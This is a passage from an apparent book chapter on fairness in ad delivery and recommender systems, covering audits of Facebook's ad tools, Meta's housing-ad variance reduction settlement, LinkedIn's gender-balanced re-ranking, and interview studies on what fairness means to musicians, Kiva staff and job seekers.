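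Under the settlement, the version of the tool for housing, employment and credit adverts could no longer use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or the "interested in" field. This version, called Special Ad Audiences, could still use country, region, profession and field of study, and Facebook said the tool would look for similarities in online behaviour. The original remained available for other adverts, so researchers could compare a large commercial system with and without the removed fields.

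Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, made lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men and women. They gave each list to both tools, and each tool returned an audience equal to 1 per cent of the US population. They then showed both audiences the same advert for Google's search engine, with neutral text about searching the web. Facebook did not check whether adverts labelled as housing, employment or credit really were, so the researchers could also use this advert with the new tool.

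When the source list contained only women, the ordinary tool delivered ads to an audience that was 96.1 per cent women, and the new tool to one that was 91.2 per cent women. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99 per cent men with the ordinary tool and over 95 per cent with the new one. If an unskewed audience would be half women, deleting the fields removed only about a tenth of the skew towards women.

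The results for age were more mixed. Each row below starts from a list of voters in a single age group and gives the share of deliveries that went to that same group:

| Age of voters on the list | Ordinary tool | Without protected fields |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| 25–34 | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 35–44 | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| 45–54 | 49.7% | 32.6% |
| 55–64 | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| 65 and over | 66.4% | 48.5% |

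Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the new audiences as almost as biased as the old ones. This is true for young people, but the change was substantial above 35. Many of the deliveries lost by the listed age group went to neighbouring groups, though. For the 35–44 list, the average age of those who saw the advert fell only from 36.0 to 33.8.

These percentages describe who saw the advert, which is not quite the same as who was in the audience. When the ordinary tool was given a list with equal numbers of men and women, about 70 per cent of the people who saw the advert were men. Under-25s still received 65 to 70 per cent of deliveries when the list had four voters over 65 for every one under 25. Ad delivery probably added some skew, but it should affect both tools about equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual figures.

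### Race and politics, measured indirectly

Facebook does not report delivery by race or political views, so Sapiezynski and colleagues had to use its estimates of how many people an advert could reach to study these. Suppose they want to know how many white voters are in an audience that Facebook estimates at 397,000 reachable people in North Carolina. When they exclude a large list of white voters, the estimate falls to 360,000, so about 37,000 people from the list were in the audience. The whole list has a reach of 81,000, so the audience contains about 46 per cent of it.

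They repeated this for Black and white voters, and for registered Democrats and Republicans. In the table, "same group" is the share of the large list from the same group as the source list that ended up in the audience, and "other group" is the share of the opposite list:

| Source list | Ordinary tool: same group | Other group | New tool: same group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 61.0% | 16.0% | 62.3% | 12.3% |
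| White voters | 42.0% | 16.9% | 35.8% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | 51.6% | 31.8% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | 50.0% | 28.1% | 47.0% | 25.0% |

With the ordinary tool, a list of Black voters produced an audience that contained 3.8 times as large a share of the Black list as of the white one. With the new tool, the ratio was 5.1. Removing the protected fields did not lower the ratio in any row of the table, although the racial skew was slightly smaller with the new tool when they repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race. (Race was not among the deleted fields, but ZIP code, a common proxy for it, was.)

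This evidence is weaker than the results for sex and age. In the worked example, over 300,000 people in the audience did not come from the white list. Most people in these audiences were on none of the researchers' lists, so their race and politics are unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore call the results suggestive, not conclusive.

### An employer that wants more of the same

Sapiezynski and colleagues also tested the tool as an employer might use it, with Facebook as the employer. They generated all 12,356,604 email addresses made of two to five letters followed by "@fb.com", and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. They built one Special Ad audience from this list and another from random American phone numbers, then showed the same job advert to both.

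Men received 88 per cent of the ads delivered to the audience based on Facebook's employees, compared with 54 per cent for the random audience. Men aged 25 to 34 received 48 per cent, compared with 15 per cent. An employer who chose this tool to avoid discrimination would have advertised mainly to people like its current staff, without seeing sex or age at any point.

The settlement required only fairness through unawareness, and Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking it or of building the tool badly. Unawareness fails here for the same reason as in classifiers. The result therefore provides little evidence about stronger methods such as attribute erasure, which Facebook was not required to try.

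In another test, they advertised two kinds of job to an audience built from random phone numbers, which they expected to be roughly balanced by sex. The people who saw the supermarket adverts were 72 per cent women, and those who saw the artificial intelligence adverts were 66 per cent men. Even if a platform could use erasure to balance every target audience perfectly, its delivery system could still divide the audience by sex when it chose who would see each job.

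### Real vacancies in six countries

Later tests found similar patterns outside the United States. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook in the United Kingdom. Arab News reported that 96 per cent of those who saw the mechanic advert were men and 95 per cent of those who saw the nursery nurse advert were women. The audience for the pilot advert was 75 per cent men, and the audience for the psychologist advert was 77 per cent women. Global Witness quoted a statement from Facebook saying that its system uses different kinds of information to try to show people the adverts that will interest them most.

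In 2023, Global Witness extended the tests to France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa, as well as the United Kingdom. Across the six countries, according to Ekklesia, men made up 90.9 per cent of those who saw the mechanic adverts, and women 78.6 per cent of those who saw the preschool teacher adverts. In the Netherlands, 97 per cent of those who saw an advert for a receptionist job were women. The adverts were for real vacancies and used neutral wording and pictures. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) notes that advertisers have to choose one of Facebook's campaign objectives, and that Facebook then used its own predictions to select which users saw the adverts.

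These tests compare different occupations, as Ali and colleagues did, so part of the gap could come from differences in qualifications. Far more men than women are qualified mechanics, for example. The 2021 audit compared pairs of similar jobs, so qualifications are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but that audit covered only American users.

### Why outsiders cannot find the cause

An auditor who buys adverts can rule out some explanations but cannot look inside the system. For example, the invisible pictures indicate that Facebook classified images automatically, but not what it did with the result. It may have used the sex in each user's profile, or it may have matched the picture to users' past clicks without using sex. Deleting the sex field would help remove the bias only in the first case.

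Users' preferences are harder still to separate from the system's mistakes. Suppose 300 of a platform's 1,000 men and 60 of its 1,000 women are interested in a mechanic job. Interested users click on the advert 5 per cent of the time, and the others never click. If the platform identifies the interested users perfectly and shows the advert only to them, the audience is 83 per cent male, and the men and women who see it click at the same rate.

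Now suppose that 300 women are interested, but the platform recognises only 60 of them. The auditor gets the same figures, although 240 women have missed a job they might have wanted. The skew now reflects a fault of the kind that Yao and Huang called underestimation, rather than preferences as in the first case.

Some evidence suggests that preferences do not fully explain who sees an advert. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier field test by Lambrecht and others, in which adverts for careers in science and technology reached more men although women clicked on them more often, probably because advertising to women cost more. But the users who see an advert are not a random sample, so we cannot tell from their clicks how many others would have been interested.

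The obvious way to find out is to show some job adverts to randomly chosen users and compare their responses. Ali and colleagues suggest random delivery within the target audience as a possible remedy for skew, and it would also provide this information. Only the platform can deliver adverts randomly, because delivery was still skewed under the "reach" objective. Imana and colleagues say that without users' profiles and browsing data they could not test equal opportunity or the preference-based condition of Kim and colleagues. Burke's example of the optimistic clickers suggests that even a perfect measure of preferences would not settle whether a job platform should follow them.

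### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

A court or regulator can get around part of this problem by making the platform explain the results. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did so in Opinion 2025-17, issued on 18 February 2025 after complaints from Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarise its reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing people job adverts is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta, Facebook's parent company, must provide it without discrimination. The tests created a presumption of indirect gender discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut it.

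The Institute held that Meta must monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it. The complainants thus won without having to identify the faulty component. However, the Institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness had also found that some adverts reached certain age groups more than others.

The French equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the watchdog's finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". The watchdog gave Meta three months to correct the problem, so the deadline should have fallen in early 2026. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the ruling in early November.

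Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (16 October 2026) reviews the dispute and mentions no later ruling in either country and no correction by Meta in response. Meta had argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told the agency that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, age, interests and location. If Bannor's account is right, the delivery system did not ignore gender, unlike the audience tool that Facebook changed in 2019.

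Facebook has stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode in the United States, and later in Canada and the EU. This prevents an employer from deliberately excluding women, but the platform can still show the advert mostly to men. Ali and colleagues warned in 2019 that such limits could make the platform's delivery choices more influential, because advertisers would use broader audiences and leave more of the selection to the platform. A 2022 settlement in the United States addressed delivery by requiring Meta to correct who sees housing adverts.

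## Reports from platforms that corrected outcomes instead of inputs

After Facebook deleted sex, age and postcode from its audience tool in 2019, the audiences were nearly as skewed by sex as before. Meta's 2022 settlement limited how far the people who saw a housing advert could differ from the people eligible to see it, so the company had to measure the difference and correct it. LinkedIn had already done something similar in 2018, without a lawsuit, in its search tool for recruiters.

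### What the settlement required

The US housing department opened a case against Meta in 2018 and brought a formal charge in 2019. The Justice Department sued in June 2022, in its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged disparate treatment, because Meta had built algorithms that relied on protected characteristics, and disparate impact, because those algorithms affected groups differently.

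Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) imposed a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and ended the use of Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts. It also required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System to narrow the differences in sex and estimated race between the users eligible to see an advert and those who actually saw it. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on how much the system had to narrow these differences. Otherwise, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have gone back to court. They agreed in January 2023, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

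### Measuring the gap

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of adverts they saw in that time. For a group g, this gives

$$\text{eligible ratio}_g = \frac{\text{all adverts seen by eligible users in } g}{\text{all adverts seen by eligible users}}$$

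Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women fit the targeting for a flat, and in the past month each man saw 400 adverts and each woman saw 600. The eligible ratio is 40 per cent for men and 60 per cent for women, even though the audience is half men and half women. The baseline therefore depends on how much each group uses the platform.

The delivery ratio is the share of this particular advert's impressions that went to the group, where an impression is one showing of the advert to one user. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

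$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \big|\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\big|$$

If the eligible ratio is 50/50 but men receive 40 per cent of impressions and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Closing the gap would require moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men. For race, the sum covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

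This is close to statistical parity for each advert. Like parity, it does not account for who wants the flat, and that omission is easier to defend for housing than it would be for music.

Users report their own sex in their profiles, but Meta does not keep data on their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname and that of a postcode area:

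$$\Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto \Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times \Pr(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 per cent are Black, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white one to live in a certain area. The weights are 0.6 × 1 for white and 0.4 × 4 for Black, so someone with that surname in that area has a 73 per cent chance of being Black. Meta uses a threshold of 50 per cent, so it would count this person as Black.

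### Raising and lowering bids

To change who sees an advert, the system changes the advertiser's bid. In the auction formula from the previous section, it adds a multiplier:

$$\text{total value} = \text{multiplier} \times \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

A hypothetical housing advert has the same numbers as the warehouse job. Its value is 0.025 for the man and 0.015 for the woman, with 0.005 of each coming from quality and the rest from the bid. The best rival advert is worth 0.020, so only the man sees the housing advert. The platform could close the gap between them by multiplying bids for the woman by 1.6, which would raise the advert's value for her to 0.021, and both would see it. It could also close the gap by multiplying bids for the man by 0.7, but that would lower the value for him to 0.019, and neither would see it.

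A machine-learning module sets the direction of the bid change by predicting whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to reduce the gap. According to Imana and colleagues' 2025 evaluation, the module does not receive any individual's sex or race. Its inputs are the advert's latest measured variance, with random noise added for privacy, and an embedding that summarises the user who might see the advert.

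The embedding must therefore carry some information about sex and race for the module to select whose bids to raise. If Meta had used attribute erasure to remove that information, the module would have had to select at random unless it had another source.

### Targets and results

Meta had to bring only a share of its housing adverts within the limit. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out coverage targets for the share whose variance had to fall below 10 or 5 per cent. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. For adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, the share that had to be within 10 per cent by sex rose from 82.6 per cent in April to 91.7 per cent in December.

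The outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked compliance every four months. The table compares the final targets with the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| Variance limit | Over 1,000 impressions: target | Result | At least 300 impressions: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
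| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta beat every target. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they were a limited check because they used totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method of calculation on an artificial dataset and found that the results were sensitive to the threshold used for estimating race. It judged a 50 per cent threshold reasonable because that is common practice. It did not run adverts of its own. Meta had proposed Guidehouse as reviewer, with the government's consent, and paid its fees.

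### An outside test

Imana and colleagues ran adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and falsely declared some of them as housing, which switches the system on. They used non-housing adverts because Meta forbids placing a housing advert without declaring it as one. Each pair consisted of the same advert with and without the housing label, on a budget of $20 for one day. Six adverts, two attributes (sex and race) and three repeats made 36 pairs.

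Without the system, the variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10 per cent in every pair and below 5 per cent in 15 of them. The variance by sex needed much less correction. It was already under 5 per cent without the system in 15 of 18 cases, or 83 per cent, which almost meets the 84.5 per cent target. These adverts were few and none was for housing, but the results suggest that a coverage figure alone is a poor measure of how much the system achieved.

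The measurements are somewhat circular. Only Meta knows the true eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of all the adverts with the system switched on. Those adverts will tend to look close to a baseline calculated from them. The estimate can be partly checked against the audience's makeup. The researchers had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, so the audience was about 43 per cent Black. The estimated baseline was 42 per cent. For women, both figures were 55 per cent.

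Along with the improvement, adverts with the system on reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.0 per cent. These are largely the same finding, because reaching a tenth fewer people on a fixed budget means spending about a ninth more on each. The two versions of each advert had to run on separate audiences to avoid competing with each other, so rival advertisers could account for some of the difference in any one pair. They are less likely to explain an average over 36 pairs. The housing label might also affect delivery in some other way that outsiders cannot rule out.

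Without the system, the hair advert went mostly to Black users. With the system, both groups being compared saw less of the advert in four of six tests. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it without a matching gain for the other. This is the levelling down that Ekstrand and Pera objected to in recommendation quality, here on a live platform.

### What the terms left open

The agreement's targets limit the gap between groups but not the total number of impressions, so Meta could comply by showing housing adverts to fewer people. Imana and colleagues recommend a rule that total impressions must not fall.

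They also object that the settlement counts impressions rather than people. Showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a variance of zero against a 50/50 baseline. Counting the people reached would fix this.

The targets also count an advert with a thousand impressions as much as one with a million. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues took nearly 33,000 political adverts from Meta's public library, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The 81 per cent target for race lets Meta leave out 19 per cent of adverts. If it left out the largest 19 per cent of this sample, 79 per cent of the impressions would go uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this, though the reviewer could easily have checked, and the spread of sizes may differ among housing adverts.

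The terms also covered only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair advert. The share going to Black users was 43 to 44 per cent when the advert was labelled as housing, 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as a job or credit advert, and 60 to 65 per cent when it had no label. With both the job and credit labels, the variance stayed above the 10 per cent limit for housing. One advert on three audiences is thin evidence, but it suggests that the system corrected much less where no court had set a target.

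### Splitting the budget

To test whether any correction would have made adverts more expensive, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler one. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the total with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system.

In another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in the large majority of cases for Black users, white users, men and women alike, so they cost less per person. The extra cost of Meta's system was therefore not necessary for a more balanced audience.

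Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. If it costs £5 to show an advert to a thousand women and £4 to show it to a thousand men, a £10 budget for each group buys 2,000 impressions for women and 2,500 for men. The variance from a 50/50 baseline is about 0.06, which is within the looser housing limit but not the stricter one. A platform could correct for this by adjusting the budgets.

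The larger obstacle is that an ordinary advertiser could not split a budget this way. The researchers knew their audience's race and sex from voter records, but a landlord usually has no such list, and Meta does not let housing advertisers target by sex or race. Meta would have to split the budget itself, using the estimates of race it already uses. It would then be explicitly allocating money by race, much as Hardt and colleagues' separate cut-offs explicitly use group membership, and might face the same complaint of disparate treatment. Imana and colleagues offer budget splitting as proof that something better is possible, not as a finished design.

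### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Its injunction and the court's power to enforce it applied only during the four-year term. Unless the parties agreed to an extension, Meta has since been free to change the system or turn it off, and it is unclear whether it has done so. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the latest from late 2024, so it does not cover the last 17 months of the term.

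The weak results for job and credit adverts are a reason to doubt that a voluntary version would do as much. But the government's promise not to sue over these allegations also lasted only for the agreement's term, and the government could, under the agreement's wording, bring a new case over Meta's later conduct.

### Re-ranking candidates at LinkedIn

Recruiters pay to search LinkedIn's members for people to contact about jobs. They see a list of everyone who meets their search criteria, ranked by a model's estimate of how likely each person is to lead to a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn added a step that reorders the list so that its gender balance matches that of the people who meet the criteria.

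If a group makes up a share p of those people, then among the top k places it should have

$$\lfloor pk \rfloor \;\leq\; \text{number of candidates from the group} \;\leq\; \lceil pk \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. The condition applies to every k, so the system can't push all the women to the bottom of a page that is balanced overall. The algorithm fills the list from the top:

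1. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
2. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

Suppose 60 per cent of the qualified candidates are men and 40 per cent are women. The best men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.90, and the best women score 0.89 and 0.85. Sorting by score puts four men first and then a woman. Under the rule, men still take the first two places, but the top three should include at least one woman (0.4 × 3, rounded down), so the woman with 0.89 comes third. The man with 0.91 comes fourth. The top five should include at least two women (0.4 × 5), so the woman with 0.85 comes fifth and the man with 0.90 drops out.

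The rule depends on who is already in the list, so it avoids the limitation that Singh and colleagues later proved for scoring candidates one at a time. Geyik and colleagues prove that it always meets the minimums with up to three groups, provided each has enough candidates, but it can fail with four. Suppose two groups each make up 40 per cent of candidates and two others 10 per cent each. If the highest scorers come from the two small groups, they take the first two places. Both large groups must then have a candidate in the top three, but only one place is left. This matters to a platform that wants to balance gender and age together, since three gender categories and three age bands make nine groups. Geyik and colleagues give another algorithm that never fails in this way, but LinkedIn chose the simpler rule because it only needed to balance gender.

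LinkedIn had practical reasons for correcting the list rather than the model. The same correction works with any model, so engineers can replace the model without redoing the fairness work. LinkedIn also applies business rules after scoring, such as removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, and these could undo an earlier correction. Proxies for gender are also hard to remove from the data, especially when the features keep changing. LinkedIn does not reject the other approaches and describes its own as a fail-safe.

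### The live test

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the new ranking for three weeks on a random half of its recruiter accounts. The test included hundreds of thousands of users overall. The share of searches whose results met the minimum for each gender at every position in the ranking rose from 33 to 95 per cent.

Geyik and colleagues also report the "skew" of the worse-represented gender in the top 100, which is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its intended share. The average went from −0.259 to −0.011. By their formula, which uses natural logarithms, that gender had been getting about 23 per cent fewer places than intended and now got about 1 per cent fewer. (Their worked example seems to use logarithms to base 10, in which case the original shortfall was about 45 per cent.)

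There was no significant change in the number of messages recruiters sent or the number that got a positive reply. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiter accounts worldwide.

This is a randomised test on a working product, which is rare in this field, though LinkedIn's own staff ran and reported it. It provides limited evidence about fairness. The algorithm is built to meet the minimums, so the rise to 95 per cent confirms only that it worked as designed. The reported message counts are not broken down by the sex of the person contacted, so they do not show whether recruiters wrote to more women or scrolled past them as before. The published figures also leave out hires.

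The baseline also depends on who counts as qualified. Geyik and colleagues relate their rule to equal opportunity by treating everyone who meets the search criteria as qualified. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience, the baseline excludes women who took time off to raise children, and a list that matches it perfectly will still leave them out. Using the gender balance of all candidates would avoid this, but that would be statistical parity, with its usual drawbacks.

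### Who pays for the correction

Different people lost out on each platform. At Meta, advertisers paid more for each person they reached, and some users lost the chance to see a housing advert. At LinkedIn, the test detected no loss for recruiters, but some candidates dropped out of the top five, such as the man with a score of 0.90.

When a candidate loses a place on a recruiter's list, it goes to another candidate for the same job, so a correction can move opportunities from one group to another but can't reduce the number of places. On Facebook, a housing advert can lose an auction to an advert for something else, such as shoes. Lowering its bid can therefore take a housing opportunity from one person without giving it to anyone else, and raising the bid costs the advertiser money. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could change how it sets prices for these adverts and bear part of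 the cost.

The customers' attitudes probably also differed. Geyik and colleagues mention a "keen interest" among LinkedIn's customers in finding diverse candidates, so LinkedIn's correction gave many recruiters something they wanted. By contrast, correcting ad delivery gets a landlord fewer viewers for the same $20.

### Correcting an outcome requires knowing the group

Both systems need the protected attribute, or an estimate of it, to work. Meta has to total its impressions by sex and race before it can calculate a variance. LinkedIn has to assign each candidate a gender, which it infers, before it can choose who comes next. The government had accused Meta of relying on race to deliver adverts, and the agreed remedy requires Meta to estimate its users' race, although only for use in totals.

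Errors in these estimates can hide the problem the system is meant to find. Suppose half of an advert's eligible audience is Black and half white, but only 34 per cent of impressions go to Black users, a true variance of 16 per cent. If the method misclassifies a quarter of each group, the measured share of Black users is 0.34 × 0.75 + 0.66 × 0.25, or 42 per cent. The measured baseline is still 50 per cent, so the measured variance is 8 per cent and the advert falls within the 10 per cent limit. Imana and colleagues warn of such underestimates and suggest methods that account for uncertain labels.

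Asking people directly would avoid some of these errors and the objections to guessing, but once a ranking depends on the answer, a candidate may do better by giving a false one. Geyik and colleagues leave open how to design a system that gives people no reason to answer falsely.

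## Interviews on what fairness means to the people affected

The US government made Meta correct its housing adverts for sex and estimated race, and LinkedIn chose to correct its rankings for gender. When researchers asked musicians, lenders' agents, job seekers and engineers what they would correct for, they often mentioned gender, but also being unknown, coming from a small country and having a loan request that was about to expire.

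### Musicians on gender, fame and place

For *What is fair?*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians, seven men and two women, who had started their careers in Spain, Uruguay or Cuba. They asked, for example, which of the musicians' songs a streaming service should recommend more, how many recommendations in a hundred should go to new artists, and whether a service should try to change what people listen to.

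All nine interviewees said they wanted services to promote women's music until listening was balanced between the sexes. One argued for this on the grounds that women are half the world's population. Balanced listening is a much stronger demand than LinkedIn's rule, which follows the make-up of the available candidates. If women were 20 per cent of a service's artists and got half of the recommendations, the average woman would get four times the exposure of the average man.

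The musicians also agreed that services should not steer listeners towards particular styles of music. One saw no contradiction between this and an even split between the sexes. She said that whether someone likes a song depends on things like its style, not the artist's sex, so an even split need not deprive listeners of anything they enjoy.

According to Ferraro and colleagues, gender came up in answer to an open question that did not mention it. However, their published list of questions gives gender as an example in the question about changing listening habits, and their count of statements by topic shows none on gender from one of the nine interviewees. The agreement may have been a little less spontaneous, and less complete, than it sounds.

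All nine also wanted services to recommend less popular artists. One described being stuck in a circle, because services don't recommend rarely played songs, so those songs stay rarely played. The nine disagreed more about local music. Three wanted quotas for it, and five were unsure about quotas but wanted some promotion of it. One musician preferred to define local music by distance rather than nationality, because near Uruguay's border with Brazil, the Brazilian influence is stronger. Another wanted large countries to have quotas for music from small ones. Three thought artists with more songs should get more recommendations, four disagreed, and two couldn't decide.

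Some complaints were about how a service presented artists rather than how much exposure it gave them. One musician disliked seeing ten-year-old songs at the top of his band's profile, and automatic playlists that put the band next to others whose politics he rejected. Both problems could remain even if the band received its fair share of attention.

### Four ideas of fairness at Kiva

Burke used the charitable lending site Kiva as an example in 2017, and two studies have since looked at its staff. For *The Many Faces of Fairness* (2023), Smith, Buhayh and colleagues interviewed 23 employees from nine teams about how they applied fairness in their jobs and what made it difficult.

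The answers fell into four groups. Some employees judged fairness by consequences and wanted to promote the loans that would do the most good or carry the least risk. Others wanted equal opportunity for people with little access to credit. Some thought lenders should decide for themselves which borrowers deserve a loan. Others thought Kiva has duties to everyone involved and should make proper rules and follow them, which leaves open what the rules should be.

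These ideas conflict, sometimes even within one group. Several employees said that the loans that help most are often risky, because helping someone out of poverty can mean lending to a person who may not be able to repay. One employee thought this conflict was exaggerated, since money that is repaid can be lent again. The arithmetic gives that view some support. If lenders always re-lent whatever they got back, $25 would fund a total of $625 in loans at a repayment rate of 96 per cent, but only $125 at 80 per cent. Each dollar of the riskier lending would have to do five times as much good to achieve the same overall benefit.

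### Should Kiva promote women's loans or men's?

Kiva was set up to reach people whom ordinary finance excludes. They are disproportionately women, and historically 80 per cent of Kiva's loans have gone to women. But three of the employees said that on Kiva itself, women are more likely than men to get funded, because many lenders prefer to lend to them.

An employee who wants to correct the world's unequal access to credit would therefore promote women's loans, while one who wants equal chances on the site would promote men's. Both choices are consistent with setting A to "sex" in the parity formula, because A specifies which groups to compare but not whether to compare their chances in the world or on the website. One employee added that in some countries a man may be his household's only earner, so the right answer could vary by country.

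Suppose Kiva settles this and decides to equalise men's and women's chances on the site. It still has to deal with region, since one employee said that loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia fund more slowly than those in Africa. Here are some invented figures for 100 loan requests in each of four groups:

| Group | Funded before | Funded after |
|---|---|---|
| Women, East Africa | 95 | 95 |
| Men, East Africa | 85 | 95 |
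| Women, Eastern Europe | 75 | 65 |
| Men, Eastern Europe | 65 | 65 |

At first, lenders fund 85 per cent of the women's requests and 75 per cent of the men's. A system that has to close this gap, and has learned that lenders like African loans, might promote African men over Eastern European women. Both sexes then reach parity at 80 per cent, but the gap between the regions grows from 20 points to 30.

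Kiva could add region as a second attribute, but the employees described other disadvantages too. Small businesses in the United States struggle on the site, partly because some lenders believe $25 goes further in a poorer country. Some lenders won't fund beauty salons. Borrowers who don't smile in their photographs may also be at a disadvantage, and smiling for a camera depends partly on culture. Two sexes, eight regions, ten kinds of business and two facial expressions already make 320 groups, many of which would contain very few loans.

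Urgency doesn't fit this scheme because it isn't a lasting characteristic of a person. Any loan that goes unfunded long enough will reach its last day. Yet urgency was among the staff's main concerns in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, which reports on three workshops with nine Kiva employees between December 2024 and June 2025. The employees planned search results for a new lender and emails to existing ones, then chose three indicators of fairness. The most popular choices were lender conversion (how many lenders become regular users) and the funding rates of loans about to expire or nearly fully funded.

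Neither of these is a protected attribute, although the researchers' proposed indicators include borrowers' age and gender. One employee argued for lender conversion, saying that more lending means more funded borrowers, but admitted that Kiva can't pursue it without favouring some loans over others. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as a farmers' market moves its vendors between stalls. A third worried about "playing God" and wanted to give lenders good filters and let them choose.

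### Hiring, where the answer changed with the question

Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency whose software suggests candidates to its recruiters. The interviewees were ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five client organisations.

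The interviewers first asked what fairness in hiring meant. Most people said that only qualifications should count, which is close to fairness through unawareness. Later the interviewers asked how to check a list of 20 recommended candidates for fairness, and many now wanted to compare the list with the pool of qualified candidates. One recruiter said that if the pool were half women and 18 of the 20 were women, there would be a problem. That check is statistical parity among the qualified, and it requires knowing everyone's gender. Only one of the 40 interviewees fully supported equal quotas. A job seeker pointed out that a list of nurses with equal numbers of men and women would over-represent men.

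The change may reflect second thoughts, but the interviewers had also prompted it. Between the two questions, they gave their own definition of fairness, which mentioned age, gender and race, and described a search for an IT manager in which only men appeared near the top of the results.

The job seekers' experiences are better evidence that protected attributes matter. In the survey Kaya and Bogers used to recruit interviewees, 74 of 246 job seekers said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. Age was by far the most common suspected reason, followed by gender. LinkedIn's correction covers only gender, so it would not address unfair treatment based on age.

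Two sales managers also said that small companies should be able to reach the same candidates as large ones, and one suspected that recruiters work harder for a famous brand without noticing it. Three job seekers said that fairness included getting feedback from the employer, such as a reason for being turned down, which no change to the ranking would provide.

### Users and engineers

Most users of recommenders have probably never considered whether the system is fair to anyone but themselves. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked 30 students at an American university how they thought recommenders worked and what fairness meant in that context. Very few had thought about fairness to providers. After a short discussion, many said it was important to them, and one sympathised with sellers and musicians competing against people who were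 "already big".

The interviewers then asked how a site like Kiva should explain such a policy. Most of the students wanted to be told about it. Several found it manipulative to nudge people towards certain items without saying so, and wanted to choose between fair and purely personalised recommendations.

Engineers, by contrast, have to turn one of these ideas into a number. Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023), in *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems*, describe how hard practitioners find it to pick a measure that suits their system from the many in the literature. Practitioners have to decide whose interests come first and whether to measure the whole set of recommendations or just the top few.

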